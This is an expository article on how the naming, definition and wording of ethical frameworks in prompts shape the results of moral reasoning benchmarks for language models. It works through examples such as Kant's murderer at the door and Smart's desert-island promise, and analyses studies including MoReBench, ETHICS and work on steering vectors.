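# How the wording of ethical frameworks in prompts shapes moral evaluation results for language models

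## What is tested when a model is given an ethical framework

Researchers who study how language models handle right and wrong often borrow their questions from moral philosophy. Some give a model a dilemma and ask it to judge as a follower of a particular ethical theory would. Others let the model answer freely and then assess which theory the answer resembles. In both cases, the result depends partly on the prompt and on the instructions for grading the answer.

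A dilemma that philosophers were already discussing in the eighteenth century shows how the theories differ. A man is hiding in a friend's house from someone who wants to kill him. The pursuer demands to know from the friend whether the man is there. The friend has to answer yes or no, and only a lie is likely to save the man's life.

Immanuel Kant thought that the householder must tell the truth. In *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797), he called truthfulness "a sacred unconditional command of reason". He argued that a lie makes declarations in general less credible and so weakens every right that rests on contract, which wrongs humanity even if it wrongs nobody in particular. This is a deontological argument because it appeals to duty. A consequentialist compares what would follow from each answer and recommends the lie, because deceiving the murderer is better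 than letting the man die. A virtue ethicist asks what an honest and compassionate person would do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Virtue Ethics* (2003), such a person treats "That would be a lie" as a strong reason against saying something, though perhaps not an overriding one. The virtue ethicist may therefore lie too, out of care for the man in hiding.

A bare yes or no from a model is weak evidence of which ethical theory, if any, lies behind it, because different theories can support the same answer. Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'*, quotes an anonymous Kantian who considered the case before Kant did and concluded that one must lie, while admitting that other Kantians maintained the opposite. This Kantian, the consequentialist and the virtue ethicist would all lie to the pursuer. In easier cases agreement is common.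 Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, note that a Kantian and a utilitarian may both refuse to deceive a friend, the Kantian because deception treats a person merely as a means and the utilitarian because the lie would reduce overall welfare.

### The three frameworks

Here, a framework is a family of moral theories that a prompt asks a model to apply or that a grader looks for in the model's answer.

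Deontology judges a choice by whether it conforms to a moral norm, such as a duty to tell the truth. In its most familiar versions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), some choices are forbidden no matter how good their effects would be. In Kant's version, a person must act on a principle they could will everyone to act on, and must treat people as ends and never merely as means.

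Consequentialism holds that whether an act is right depends only on consequences. Utilitarianism is the standard example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* explains that classic utilitarians thought an act was right if and only if no available alternative would produce a better balance of pleasure over pain, with everyone's pleasure and pain counting equally.

Virtue ethics puts character first. A virtue such as honesty is a deep-seated disposition to notice, feel and choose in certain ways, and to accept certain considerations as reasons. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) uses a short form, in which a virtuous action is one that a person of good character and practical wisdom would perform.

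Each family of ethical theories contains rival versions that can disagree about the same case, and the families share much of their vocabulary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any plausible theory has something to say about rules, consequences and virtues, and the theories differ over which of these is basic. A utilitarian can object to a broken promise because of the unhappiness it causes. Kant spends a good part of his essay on lying to a murderer discussing what might happen next. He argues that if the householder lies about where the man is, but the man has slipped out and the murderer meets him in the street, the liar may justly bear the blame for the death. A grader who sorted answers by counting words like "duty" and "outcome" could easily misclassify Kant's argument as consequentialist.

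### Application tests and leaning tests

An application test gives the model a framework and measures how well the model reasons within it. An invented example is "Answer as a Kantian deontologist. A pharmacist can save a stranger only by stealing a drug from a rival's shop. Should she steal it? Give your reasons." A leaning test gives the model no framework and measures which one its answers resemble. Deleting the first sentence of the example turns it into a leaning test.

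The first prompt tests skill in applying a theory. A model's high score on Kantian reasoning is no evidence that it favours Kantian answers when the prompt supplies no framework, just as a student can write an excellent essay on Kant without being a Kantian. Part of the benchmark *MoReBench* (2025) tests this skill with 150 scenarios, divided evenly among five theories: Kantian deontology, Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, Aristotle's virtue ethics and two theories that ground morality in agreement. People trained in moral philosophy wrote the grading criteria for each scenario and had to reason only within the theory being tested.

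The second prompt tests a tendency and has no correct answer. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) ran a leaning test on four models with dilemmas that included the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Diverting it counts as the utilitarian answer, though the label is rough because many deontologists would also divert the trolley.

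Wording can distort the results of the two tests in different ways. In an application test, the prompt may describe the theory badly or incompletely, so a low score reflects the description as well as the model. In a leaning test, the prompt may supply the theory that the grader later finds in the answer. Huang and colleagues tried to prevent this by leaving words such as "duties", "consequences" and "virtues" out of their instructions, so that any framework in the answer would come from the model.

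Some prompts are hard to classify. The main prompt in *Where Paths Split* (2026) asks for a verdict on someone's behaviour and then for one sentence stating whether the model relied on deontology or utilitarianism. It assigns neither theory, so it tests the model's own leaning. But it names both theories and provides no option for reasoning based on character.

### The parts of a prompt

Xu and Sun's set-up is useful to examine part by part because they describe everything from the instruction to the grading. They gave three models short dilemmas with a Kantian, utilitarian or neutral instruction. In the table, "scorer" means whatever classifies or grades an answer, which may be a person, a fixed rule or, as in this study, another model.

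| Part | What Xu and Sun used |
|---|---|
| Framework wording | An instruction to apply Kantian deontology or act utilitarianism, with or without a definition of the theory |
| Scenario | For example, a teacher who suspects a student of cheating can follow the school's policy or falsify evidence against the student |
| Question | A request for a decision |
| Answer format | The decision, with a concise explanation of the reasons |
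| Sampling settings | The model always continues with the likeliest next piece of text |
| Scorer's instructions | For each theory, 0 to 2 points for the standard the answer uses, for applying it to the situation and for the support it gives the conclusion |

Framework wording means the words that name, define or imply a framework. A named instruction gives only the theory's name, while a defined instruction also states what the theory says. A prompt can also imply a framework by raising considerations typical of it. For example, the prompts in *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) never use the word "deontology", but they describe a lie as "violating the universal duty to always tell the truth". Only the framework wording should specify which theory the model should use. The other parts in the table should be neutral between theories, but each can still change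 the result.

Neither a Kantian nor a utilitarian is likely to recommend falsifying evidence against a student, so the teacher's case can distinguish them only by their explanations. To distinguish them by their verdicts, a researcher needs a scenario in which two duties really conflict. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) gives an exact test for such a conflict, which a computer program can check. The facts of the situation must be compatible with each duty separately but not with both together. The case of the pursuer passes only if the facts include that the householder has to answer and that a truthful answer will give the man away. If the householder can stay silent, both duties can be kept, so there is no dilemma.

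The wording of a scenario can also introduce moral theory. In one case from Nokhiz and colleagues, a mother with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband. According to the description, telling her the truth would "respect her right to truth" but make her relive her grief. This description stays the same when the framework changes, so even an otherwise utilitarian prompt contains an appeal to rights.

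Himmelreich contrasts "Should I…?" with "Is it morally permissible…?" For an act utilitarian, these questions are nearly equivalent, because the act with the best consequences is required and the others are forbidden. Deontologists, however, recognise acts that are permissible but not required. A deontologist can say that diverting the trolley is permissible and still deny that anyone ought to do it. Switching from one question to the other can therefore change the correct answer under deontology while leaving it the same under act utilitarianism.

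Answer formats range from free prose to a single word. In *OMIT the Action* (2026), a prompt for a Benthamite judge requires exactly "yes" or "no", forbids refusing or hedging, and allows one or two sentences of justification that may use only the assigned framework. This format makes answers easy to count, but it rules out "it depends", which a careful follower of the theory would sometimes say, and forces an answer from a model that would otherwise have declined.

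Sampling settings control how the program turns probabilities into text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, and the program usually picks among them with some randomness. The same prompt can therefore yield different answers, so results should be reported as rates over repeated runs. If a model recommends the lie in 14 of 20 runs, it does so 70 per cent of the time, and "the model would lie" overstates the finding. Xu and Sun suppressed the randomness, as did Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, who set the temperature, the usual control for randomness, to zero so that others could reproduce their results. However, a single repeatable answer does not show how close the model came to giving the other one.

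The scorer also has instructions, which the tested model never sees. Under Xu and Sun's instructions, an answer earns credit for applying a theory, but not for naming it or reaching its usual verdict. A scorer given a different description of Kantian reasoning may grade the same answer differently. In a leaning test, the prompt should contain no framework wording, so the scorer's instructions may be the only text that describes the theories.

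### The model and the words

When a study reports that a model is utilitarian, or that it is better at Kantian than at virtue reasoning, how much of that is the model and how much the words? It helps to write the result R as a function of everything that went into it:

R = f(m, w, s, q, a, d, g)

Here m is the model, w the framework wording, s the scenarios, q the question, a the answer format, d the sampling settings and g the scorer with its instructions. A study that uses one version of each part measures one value of R. "This model is utilitarian" is a claim about m alone, so it is justified only if R stays roughly the same when the other parts change in ways that ought not to matter. Some changes ought to matter, such as replacing Kant's view of lying with the anonymous Kantian's. That changes the theory, and a model that then changes its verdict has followed instructions.

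A researcher can compare two models by giving them the same Kantian prompt. Comparing one model's Kantian reasoning with its virtue reasoning is harder, because the prompt's wording has to change to tell the model which theory to apply, and the scoring criteria have to change with it. If the model scores higher on Kant, it may be better at Kantian reasoning, or it may have received a clearer description of Kant's theory than of Aristotle's, or been scored on more lenient criteria.

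## What the theory names leave open, and how evaluators have filled the gap

A prompt such as "answer as a utilitarian" does not specify which version of utilitarianism to apply. Anyone who grades the answer or writes a definition into the prompt has to choose one. Evaluators have chosen differently, and their scores depend on the choice.

### Rival theories under one name

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats classic utilitarianism as a bundle of separate claims, and a philosopher can accept some without the others. One claim is that an act's own consequences determine whether it is right. Rule utilitarians reject this and hold that an act is right if it follows the rules that would have the best consequences if people generally accepted them. A rule utilitarian can therefore condemn a useful lie, on the grounds that a general rule against lying does more good than one that permits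 useful lies.

Utilitarians also disagree about what to add up. Jeremy Bentham counted pleasure and pain. Others count satisfied preferences, which gives a different total whenever people want something that will not make them happier, such as to know a painful truth. Utilitarians disagree, too, about how good an act's consequences must be. A maximiser accepts only the best available act, while a satisficer accepts any act whose consequences are good enough. A doctor who gives a tenth of her income to charity could nearly always give more, so a maximiser would say she does wrong, though a satisficer might disagree.

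Deontologists disagree mainly about whether anything can override a duty. Kant thought nothing could override the householder's duty to tell the murderer the truth. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross listed several basic duties, which he called "prima facie" duties, including keeping promises, making up for one's own wrongs and helping others. He did not rank them, so when they conflict, a person has to judge which is weightier in the circumstances. Threshold deontologists keep strict prohibitions until the stakes become very high, then let consequences decide. They might refuse to torture one prisoner to save two people but agree to do it to save a city.

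Some definitions in AI research exclude part of this range. *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Value in Large Language Models* (2024) describes deontology as concerned with obligations and prohibitions "regardless of their outcomes". That description excludes threshold deontology. It also fits Ross's theory poorly, because in his theory outcomes determine what the duty to help others requires.

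Virtue ethicists disagree about whether their theory should identify right actions at all. Rosalind Hursthouse holds in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999) that an action is right if and only if it is what a virtuous person, acting in character, would do in the circumstances. Elizabeth Anscombe suggested in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958) that it would be better to name an act's particular fault, such as untruthfulness or injustice, than to call the act "morally wrong". *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature survey, is closer to Anscombe's view than to Hursthouse's. It describes virtue ethics as mainly concerned with whether people merit praise or blame and whether they are leading worthwhile lives. A model that followed this description could discuss a dilemma without recommending any action.

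### One promise, four definitions

In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956), the philosopher J. J. C. Smart imagines promising a friend who is dying on a desert island that he will give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. After being rescued, he realises that a hospital could do more good with the money. Nobody else knows about the promise, so breaking it will not weaken anyone's faith in promises. The case is sharper if the hospital would use the money to save several lives.

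| Definition given in the prompt | Reasoning | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism: choose the act that produces the most well-being in total | The hospital will do more good than the jockey club | Hospital |
| Rule utilitarianism: follow the rules that would produce the most well-being if people generally accepted them | Dying people can rely on promises only if survivors keep them even when nobody would find out | Jockey club |
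| Kantian deontology: act only on a principle you could will everyone to act on | If everyone broke promises whenever that did more good, a promise would assure nobody of anything | Jockey club |
| Ross's deontology: weigh the duty to keep promises against the duty to help others | Several lives matter more than a gift to a jockey club | Hospital |

A prompt that uses the word "utilitarian" or "deontologist" is compatible with either verdict, because act utilitarians agree with Ross and rule utilitarians agree with Kant.

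Ross's verdict also depends on the size of the benefit. He wrote that he would break a trivial appointment to prevent a serious accident. But if keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good and breaking it would produce 1,001, he thought one should keep it. If the hospital could do only slightly more good than the jockey club, Ross would send the money to the club, while the act utilitarian would still choose the hospital.

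Even the definitions in the table leave some room for argument. A rule utilitarian might say that the best rule about promises has an exception for saving lives, in which case the hospital gets the money after all. To fix a single correct answer, the evaluator would have to specify how detailed the rules may be. Kantians similarly disagree about how to state the principle the survivor would be acting on.

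Some preference utilitarians count the dead friend's wish even though he will never know whether it came true, while Bentham would give it no weight. If the two gifts would otherwise do almost equal good, this difference decides the verdict. A satisficing consequentialist may permit either gift. A threshold deontologist needs to know whether several lives are enough to reach the threshold. Under Hursthouse's criterion, the model must imagine someone both faithful and compassionate, and reasonable people will disagree about what that person would do. A follower of Anscombe's suggestion might call one choice faithless and the other callous and say nothing more, which would look like a failure to answer if the evaluator had asked for a yes or no.

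If an evaluator writes "answer as a utilitarian" and marks only the hospital as correct, a model that gives a sound rule-utilitarian argument for the jockey club loses the point. The score then depends partly on whether the model answers as the kind of utilitarian the evaluator had in mind.

### An instruction that fits its test items

A definition in the prompt can remove the guesswork, but it can replace the theory with something else. In *Rethinking Machine Ethics*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-4 could understand and follow moral theories. For utilitarianism, they told it to "analyze the pleasantness of the action result to the person in the scenario".

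This leaves out everyone else. In the desert-island case, GPT-4 would have to consider how pleasant each gift would be for the survivor, and the patients' lives would matter only insofar as saving them pleased him. That is closer to egoism, the view that people should pursue their own good, than to any form of utilitarianism. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhou and colleagues say they adopt the "total view", which their instruction does not express. On that view, one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more well-being overall, and everyone's happiness counts equally.

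The instruction does fit the test items, which came from ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 short examples introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). For its utilitarian part, crowd workers wrote pairs of scenarios, the first more pleasant than the second "for the person in the scenario". Zhou and colleagues' instruction nearly repeats the one the workers received. Their final question to GPT-4 was "Which scenario is more pleasant?", which someone could answer well without ever having heard of utilitarianism.

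The deontology items also use a particular version of deontology. Some pair a request with an excuse for not complying, and the task is to judge whether the excuse is reasonable. Others pair a role with a supposed duty of that role. The dataset draws on Ross's idea that other considerations can override a duty, so a good excuse cancels the obligation. Kant's test of whether everyone could act on one's principle plays no part in the task. The instruction again follows the items closely, since GPT-4 had to consider whether the action or statement violated the duties or constraints of the request or role.

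Zhou and colleagues took 200 items from each part of the dataset and also tried each instruction on items meant for other theories. The table gives the percentage of GPT-4's answers that matched the dataset's labels. The harm-based instruction comes from a theory in moral psychology that people judge acts by the harm they perceive.

| Instruction | Deontology items | Utilitarian items |
|---|---|---|
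| No theory | 59.0 | 64.5 |
| Deontology | 88.5 | 71.5 |
| Utilitarianism | 71.5 | 82.0 |
| Justice | 77.0 | 73.0 |
| Harm-based | 72.5 | 74.9 |

The matching instruction produced the best result for both kinds of item, which Zhou and colleagues take as evidence that GPT-4 understands the theories and can adhere to them. But the comparison with no theory exaggerates the effect of matching the theory, because in that condition GPT-4 answered without writing an analysis first. Its accuracy also rose when it wrote an analysis under the wrong theory. The utilitarian instruction added 12.5 points on the deontology items, and the justice instruction added 18.

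Compared with the best instruction for another theory, which is a fairer baseline, the deontology instruction gained 11.5 points on its own items and the utilitarian instruction gained 7.1. With 200 items, each percentage has a standard error of about three points, so the utilitarian gain is fairly uncertain. The correct answer on the utilitarian items is also always the first scenario of the pair. If the prompts kept the scenarios in that order, a tendency to pick the first option would also have raised the score.

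The remaining gains show that GPT-4 agreed with the crowd workers more often when it received almost the same instructions as they did. Two of GPT-4's answers show why this is weak evidence that it understood utilitarianism.

In one pair of scenarios, the narrator plays the card game cribbage with his older brother, winning in one version and losing in the other. The dataset labels the narrator's win as more pleasant, which makes sense if only the narrator counts. A utilitarian who counts both brothers has no reason to prefer either result. In up to 39 per cent of the cases where GPT-4 disagreed with the utilitarian labels, its answer was that neither scenario was more pleasant. Zhou and colleagues defend these answers and blame the labels, but the table still counts the answers as errors, so GPT-4 lost points for giving what they regard as the utilitarian response.

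In the other example, a deontology item, someone is asked about missing band practice and replies that they play the trumpet in the band. Under the utilitarian instruction, GPT-4 labeled this a reasonable excuse because skipping practice might give the person free time and reduce their stress. The answer did not mention the rest of the band. Zhou and colleagues present it as a conflict between utilitarianism and deontology, but an ordinary utilitarian would also have considered how the absence affected the other players.

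Zhou and colleagues tested whether small changes to the prompt affected results on the justice items. They reversed the order of the answer choices and replaced round brackets with square ones. Accuracy under the justice instruction averaged 82.2 per cent over the three versions, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, which suggests that these changes had little effect. All three versions described justice in the same way, so the check doesn't show how much the results depend on the definitions.

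### Short definitions and unfinished ones

Even when a paper defines a theory faithfully, its test items may not test the theory as defined. *JETHICS* (Takeshita and Rzepka, 2025) presents a Japanese dataset built by the method used for ETHICS. It defines utilitarianism as the theory that an action is right if and only if it maximises overall well-being. But in its utilitarian items, the model only has to judge which of two similar situations yields more well-being. In one pair, dry air either dries a futon faster or makes someone thirsty. The items don't require choosing an action or weighing one person's interests against another's.

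The dataset also did not define well-being, so the crowd workers who checked the labels relied on their own conceptions of it. Takeshita and Rzepka measured the workers' agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.18 for the utilitarian items and 0.78 for items about the duties of a role. They attribute the low agreement on utilitarian items to the subjectivity of well-being, and they removed the items on which the workers were split. This made the labels more reliable, but different conceptions of well-being probably lead to the same label on the items that remain, so those items are of little use for finding out which conception a model applies.

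The virtue items in the same dataset pair an action with a character trait, and the model decides whether the action expresses the trait. For example, ignoring an injured cat by the roadside does not express humility. These items test whether the model understands words for character traits, but they do not test Hursthouse's criterion, because the model never has to decide what a virtuous person would do.

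GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 0.934 on the utilitarian items and 0.445 on the virtue items, but most of the gap comes from the scoring. A utilitarian item is a choice between two situations, so random guessing would score 0.5. On the virtue items, a model gets credit only if it judges every trait listed with an action correctly. Random guessing there scores 0.031, or 1 in 32, as expected for five yes-or-no judgements. If a model's errors were independent, it would need to get about 85 per cent of single judgements right to score 0.445. By the same calculation, GPT-4o's 0.876 on the role duties, which come in groups of four, corresponds to about 97 per cent. That is higher than its utilitarian score, so the theories rank differently when single judgements are counted instead of whole groups.

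*Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used even shorter definitions. The researchers gave several models summaries of 42,501 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The models rated how moral the behaviour was under several theories, each presented with a single question. For virtue, the question was whether the behaviour reflected how a virtuous person would act. For deontology, it was whether the behaviour was "required, permitted, or forbidden according to a set of rules or constraints". For utilitarianism, it was whether the behaviour brought "the greatest total benefit to the greatest number of people".

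The deontology question does not specify whose rules apply. In one post, a man had planned to pay for dinner with a date, but he asked to pay only for his own food after she indicated during the meal that she saw him as a friend. The models objected on deontological grounds that this might be inappropriate by "traditional dating norms". A rule of etiquette is a rule, so the answer fits the definition, but neither Kant nor Ross would have recognised it as a moral duty. Two groups of human annotators, one Asian and one European, judged the man's behaviour acceptable under deontology.

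The utilitarian question combines two criteria, the total benefit and the number of people who benefit. If one policy gives three people ten units of benefit each and another gives ten people two units each, the first produces the greater total (30 units against 20), but the second benefits more people. A model could use the definition to justify either choice.

Yuan and colleagues gave the human annotators somewhat fuller definitions. The annotators read that deontology "is not result-oriented" and emphasises respect for human dignity, and that utilitarians aim to maximise overall happiness or benefit. In a later stage, when the researchers adjusted one model's internal representation of a theory, the prompt contained only the theory's name. The study therefore used three wordings for what it treats as one theory. Across 400 posts, the models' combined verdict matched the human verdict 56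 per cent of the time for deontology and 61 per cent for utilitarianism. Some of the disagreement may be moral, and some may have arisen because people and models were answering different questions.

The same doubt applies to disagreement between models. Llama2-13B, a small model from Meta, agreed poorly with the combined verdict on deontology. Yuan and colleagues took such disagreement to mean that a model's representation of the theory was inadequate or skewed, but Llama2-13B may instead have applied different rules or avoided taking a side. The researchers themselves suggest that it tended to give neutral ratings, and its agreement score rose from 37.7 to 56.6 out of 100 when they counted borderline cases as morally acceptable.

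### Five longer definitions and their scores

*MoReBench* gives much fuller definitions. The prompt for its theory test begins with an instruction to reason and decide based on a named theory, then defines the theory and presents the scenario. The definitions of Bentham's and Kant's theories are about 170 words each, and the definition of Aristotle's is more than 200.

The definition of "Benthamite Act Utilitarianism" settles most of the questions that the word "utilitarianism" leaves open. It applies to individual acts, counts everyone's welfare equally and requires the act with the best overall result. It is less definite about what welfare is, allowing happiness, the satisfaction of preferences, the fulfilment of needs or "other measures of benefit". Bentham himself counted only pleasure and pain, so a model that counts preferences follows the definition but not the theory Bentham held.

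The Kantian definition includes the demands to act on principles that everyone could act on and to treat people as ends. It then lists three kinds of duty: to follow the law and respect other people's rights, to improve oneself, and to promote the happiness of others. For the pharmacist who could save a stranger with a stolen drug, the duty to follow the law forbids the theft and the duty to promote others' happiness favours it. Kant thought that duties to respect rights were strict and that the duty to help left people some choice about when and how much to help, but the definition omits this ranking. A model has to supply the ranking itself or weigh the two duties as Ross would.

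Huang and colleagues adopted the same five theories but described them in their own words. Their summary of Kant keeps universal principles and the ban on using people merely as means, but drops the duties to follow the law and to make others happy. It also says that Kantian evaluation concerns whether an action is permissible "independent of its consequences", while *MoReBench* says only that duties do not rest "solely" on consequences. If a model argued, as a Kantian, that the pharmacist should care about the stranger's happiness, the argument would fit *MoReBench*'s definition well but might look utilitarian to someone who had read only Huang and colleagues' summary.

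The definition of Aristotelian virtue ethics combines the two conceptions that divided Hursthouse and Anscombe. It first describes the theory as being about what kind of person one should be, and later states that people should make decisions by asking what a truly virtuous person would do. It also recommends developing good character through habit and education, which may be good long-term advice but does not help the pharmacist decide what to do tonight. A model could spend much of its answer on character and still follow the definition, but a grader looking for a decision might give that answer little credit.

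The other two definitions concern agreement. In T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject. In David Gauthier's contractarianism, moral rules are those that rational, self-interested people would agree to in a fair bargain.

Experts wrote at least 20 grading criteria for each scenario, working from the same definitions that the models would receive. Each criterion carried a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental), and another expert reviewed the list. A language model then decided whether an answer met each criterion. An answer that met all the desirable criteria and none of the undesirable ones would score 100, and one that did the reverse would score 0.

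Using one definition for both the prompt and the criteria is fair to the models, because graders expect only what the models have been told. But any peculiarity of the definition then affects the score twice, through what a model writes and through what the expert rewards.

The researchers scored 14 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on both their final answers and their "thinking traces", the reasoning a model produces before its answer. The averages were as follows.

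| Theory | Thinking traces | Final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| Benthamite act utilitarianism | 64.8 | 76.0 |
| Scanlonian contractualism | 62.6 | 73.1 |
| Aristotelian virtue ethics | 58.0 | 73.5 |
| Gauthierian contractarianism | 56.7 | 68.8 |

*MoReBench* emphasises the traces and concludes that models are partial to Kantian and utilitarian reasoning. It suggests that these theories are more common in academic writing, or that training on human preferences favours them. Both explanations are plausible, but the gap between Kant and Aristotle falls from 7.9 points in the traces to 3.9 in the final answers, where two models, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-30B, did better on virtue ethics than on utilitarianism. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the most extreme case, scoring 27.9 on virtue ethics in its traces and 74.6 in its final answers. For closed models such as Gemini, the published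 trace is usually a summary, so a low trace score may mean that the summary left things out.

Each theory also seems to have had its own set of scenarios. The researchers drew thirty for each of the five theories, ten from each of three sources, which accounts for all 150 in the test. If the Kantian scenarios happened to be easier to reason about, every model would do better on Kant.

The statistical test does not rule this out. After allowing for the fact that some models score higher than others overall, the researchers found that the Kantian and utilitarian trace scores exceeded those for virtue ethics and contractarianism by more than chance would readily explain (p < 0.001). The reported degrees of freedom, 4 and 52, match a test on one average per model and theory, with five theories and 14 models: 5 − 1 = 4, and 4 × (14 − 1) = 52. Such a test accounts for random variation between models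 but not for the luck of drawing 30 scenarios. If the Kantian scenarios happened to be easy, all 14 Kantian averages would rise together, and the difference between theories would be statistically significant.

The scenarios are therefore a possible source of the gap, alongside the definitions and the criteria. Using the same 30 scenarios for all five theories would rule them out as a source. Researchers could also write two defensible definitions of each theory, with matching criteria. If scores under the two definitions of Kant's theory differed by as much as the Kantian and Aristotelian scores do now, the 7.9-point gap would be poor evidence that models reason better as Kantians than as Aristotelians.

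## Naming, defining or implying a framework

Named instructions, defined instructions and implied frameworks measure slightly different things. The table shows an invented example of each for the pharmacist's dilemma about the stolen drug.

| Form | Wording | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Named instruction | "Decide as a utilitarian would." | What the model takes "utilitarian" to mean, and how well it applies that theory |
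| Defined instruction | "Decide as a utilitarian would. Utilitarians choose the act that produces the most well-being for everyone affected." | How well the model applies the stated theory, and whether the name pulls it towards another version |
| Implied framework | "Considering the effects on everyone involved, should she steal the drug?" | How the model responds when the question draws attention to effects |

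The last prompt doesn't ask for utilitarian reasoning. Ross would also consider the effects on everyone involved and might still decide that the duty not to steal matters more. A model that gave Ross's answer would be following the prompt.

### A name against a definition

Xu and Sun compared the first two forms directly. Their defined instruction kept the theory's name and added the long definition from *MoReBench*, while their neutral instruction asked only for a decision and its reasons. Three small open-weight models answered the same dilemmas under each instruction. Each answer received a Kantian score and a utilitarian score, both from 0 to 1.

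Scoring both theories makes it possible to calculate an instruction's selectivity, which shows how far it moves answers towards the requested theory and away from the rival:

selectivity = (change in the requested theory's score) − (change in the rival's score)

Both changes are relative to the neutral instruction. If a prompt only makes a model write more about ethics, both scores may rise by the same amount, in which case selectivity is zero.

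The example of the teacher who suspects a student of cheating shows how selectivity is calculated. Under the neutral instruction, the model OLMo-3-7B chose to follow the school's policy because falsifying evidence is dishonest and could harm an innocent student. This answer scored 0.83 for both Kantian and utilitarian reasoning. Under the named Kantian instruction, OLMo made the same choice, but its reason was that nobody could will the falsifying of evidence as a universal law. The Kantian score rose to 1 and the utilitarian score fell to 0, so selectivity was (1 − 0.83) − (0 − 0.83) = 1. Most of this came from the loss of utilitarian reasons.

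For each model, Xu and Sun averaged the selectivity of the Kantian and utilitarian instructions. The neutral scores cancel out in this average, which reaches its maximum of 1 if the model always gets full marks for the theory it was instructed to use and none for the other. Xu and Sun first used eight dilemmas and later added 24.

| Model | Name, first 8 dilemmas | Definition, first 8 | Name, all 32 | Definition, all 32 |
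|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Adding a long definition made almost no difference to how well these models kept the two theories apart. Over all 32 dilemmas, results with the name and with the definition never differed by more than 0.02. Llama seemed to benefit from the definition on eight of the dilemmas, but the 95 per cent intervals overlapped heavily (0.62 to 0.84 for the name and 0.73 to 0.87 for the definition).

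This doesn't show that definitions are unnecessary. Qwen scored so close to the maximum with the name alone that a definition could hardly improve its result. The names were also unusually specific. "Act utilitarianism" already rules out rule utilitarianism, and "Kantian deontology" rules out Ross's version. A prompt that says only "utilitarian" or "deontologist" leaves those alternatives open, so a definition has more to clarify.

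A baseline prompt in *Where Paths Split* gives deontology and utilitarianism percentage weights without defining either theory, and tells the model to decide close cases in favour of the theory with the higher weight. A model told to be 70 per cent utilitarian has to infer what each theory recommends and what makes a case close.

Selectivity can also miss differences between versions of a theory. Because the verdict earned no credit, Kant and the anonymous Kantian who recommended lying to the murderer could both have earned full marks. If a definition moved a model from one position to the other, its selectivity might stay the same. The exact values also depend on the scorer. Selectivity was lower for all three models when Xu and Sun had a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, score the answers.

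Because the defined instruction kept the name, the experiment can't show what a definition does alone. A researcher could separate the two effects by pairing the name with a definition of a less common version of the theory. In the desert-island case, for example, the prompt could say "utilitarian" and then define rule utilitarianism. A model that followed the definition would probably send the money to the jockey club, and one that relied on the name's usual meaning would send it to the hospital.

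Few studies make this comparison directly. Xu and Sun's covers two theories and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and there seems to be no published equivalent for the leading models of 2026. *MoReBench* tested much larger models but always gave them a definition. Larger models probably know the theories better, so a name might be enough for them as well. It is less clear whether they would follow a definition that differed from the theory's usual meaning.

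### The request that different theories share

Xu and Sun also examined how the instructions changed the models' activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as a model processes a prompt. They subtracted the activations at the end of the neutral prompt from those at the end of a prompt with the Kantian instruction. The resulting vector represents the change the Kantian instruction made at that point. They calculated a utilitarian vector in the same way.

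The two vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity between 0.85 and 0.90 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). Two vectors of equal length can each be split into a part they share and a part that is opposite in the other vector. If their cosine similarity is c, the opposite part makes up (1 − c)/2 of the squared length, which here was only 5 to 8 per cent.

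To identify the shared part, Xu and Sun told the models to apply an ethical framework without saying which one. The shared part resembled the effect of this instruction more than the effect of a non-moral paragraph as long as the definitions. Instructions to apply virtue ethics and the two theories based on agreement had a similar effect inside the models. Instructions to take an economic or legal perspective did too, but to a lesser degree. The shared part therefore looks like the effect of asking for some framework, and perhaps of asking for any specialised point of view.

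Xu and Sun then added the vectors to the models' activations while the models answered neutral prompts, a technique called steering. The Kantian and utilitarian vectors had almost the same effect on both scores and sometimes produced identical answers. The written instructions never produced identical answers, so prompts for different theories are not interchangeable, although part of their effect is the same.

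A study that compares a framework prompt only with a prompt that contains no theory measures two possible effects together. The framework prompt may change the answer because it requests a theory at all, or because it requests that particular theory.

In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models 27 variants of the trolley problem under ten framings, which produced 378 answers per framing. Models pulled the lever 66 per cent of the time when the prompt contained no theory, 82 per cent under utilitarianism and 80 per cent under virtue ethics. The utilitarian prompt raised the rate by 16 points compared with no theory but by only 2 points compared with virtue ethics, so the first comparison alone could overstate the effect of utilitarianism.

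Part of the 16-point difference may therefore come from requesting any theory at all. The figure for deontology was 63 per cent, slightly lower than with no theory, but this doesn't rule out such an effect, because deontological objections to killing could have offset a general tendency to pull the lever.

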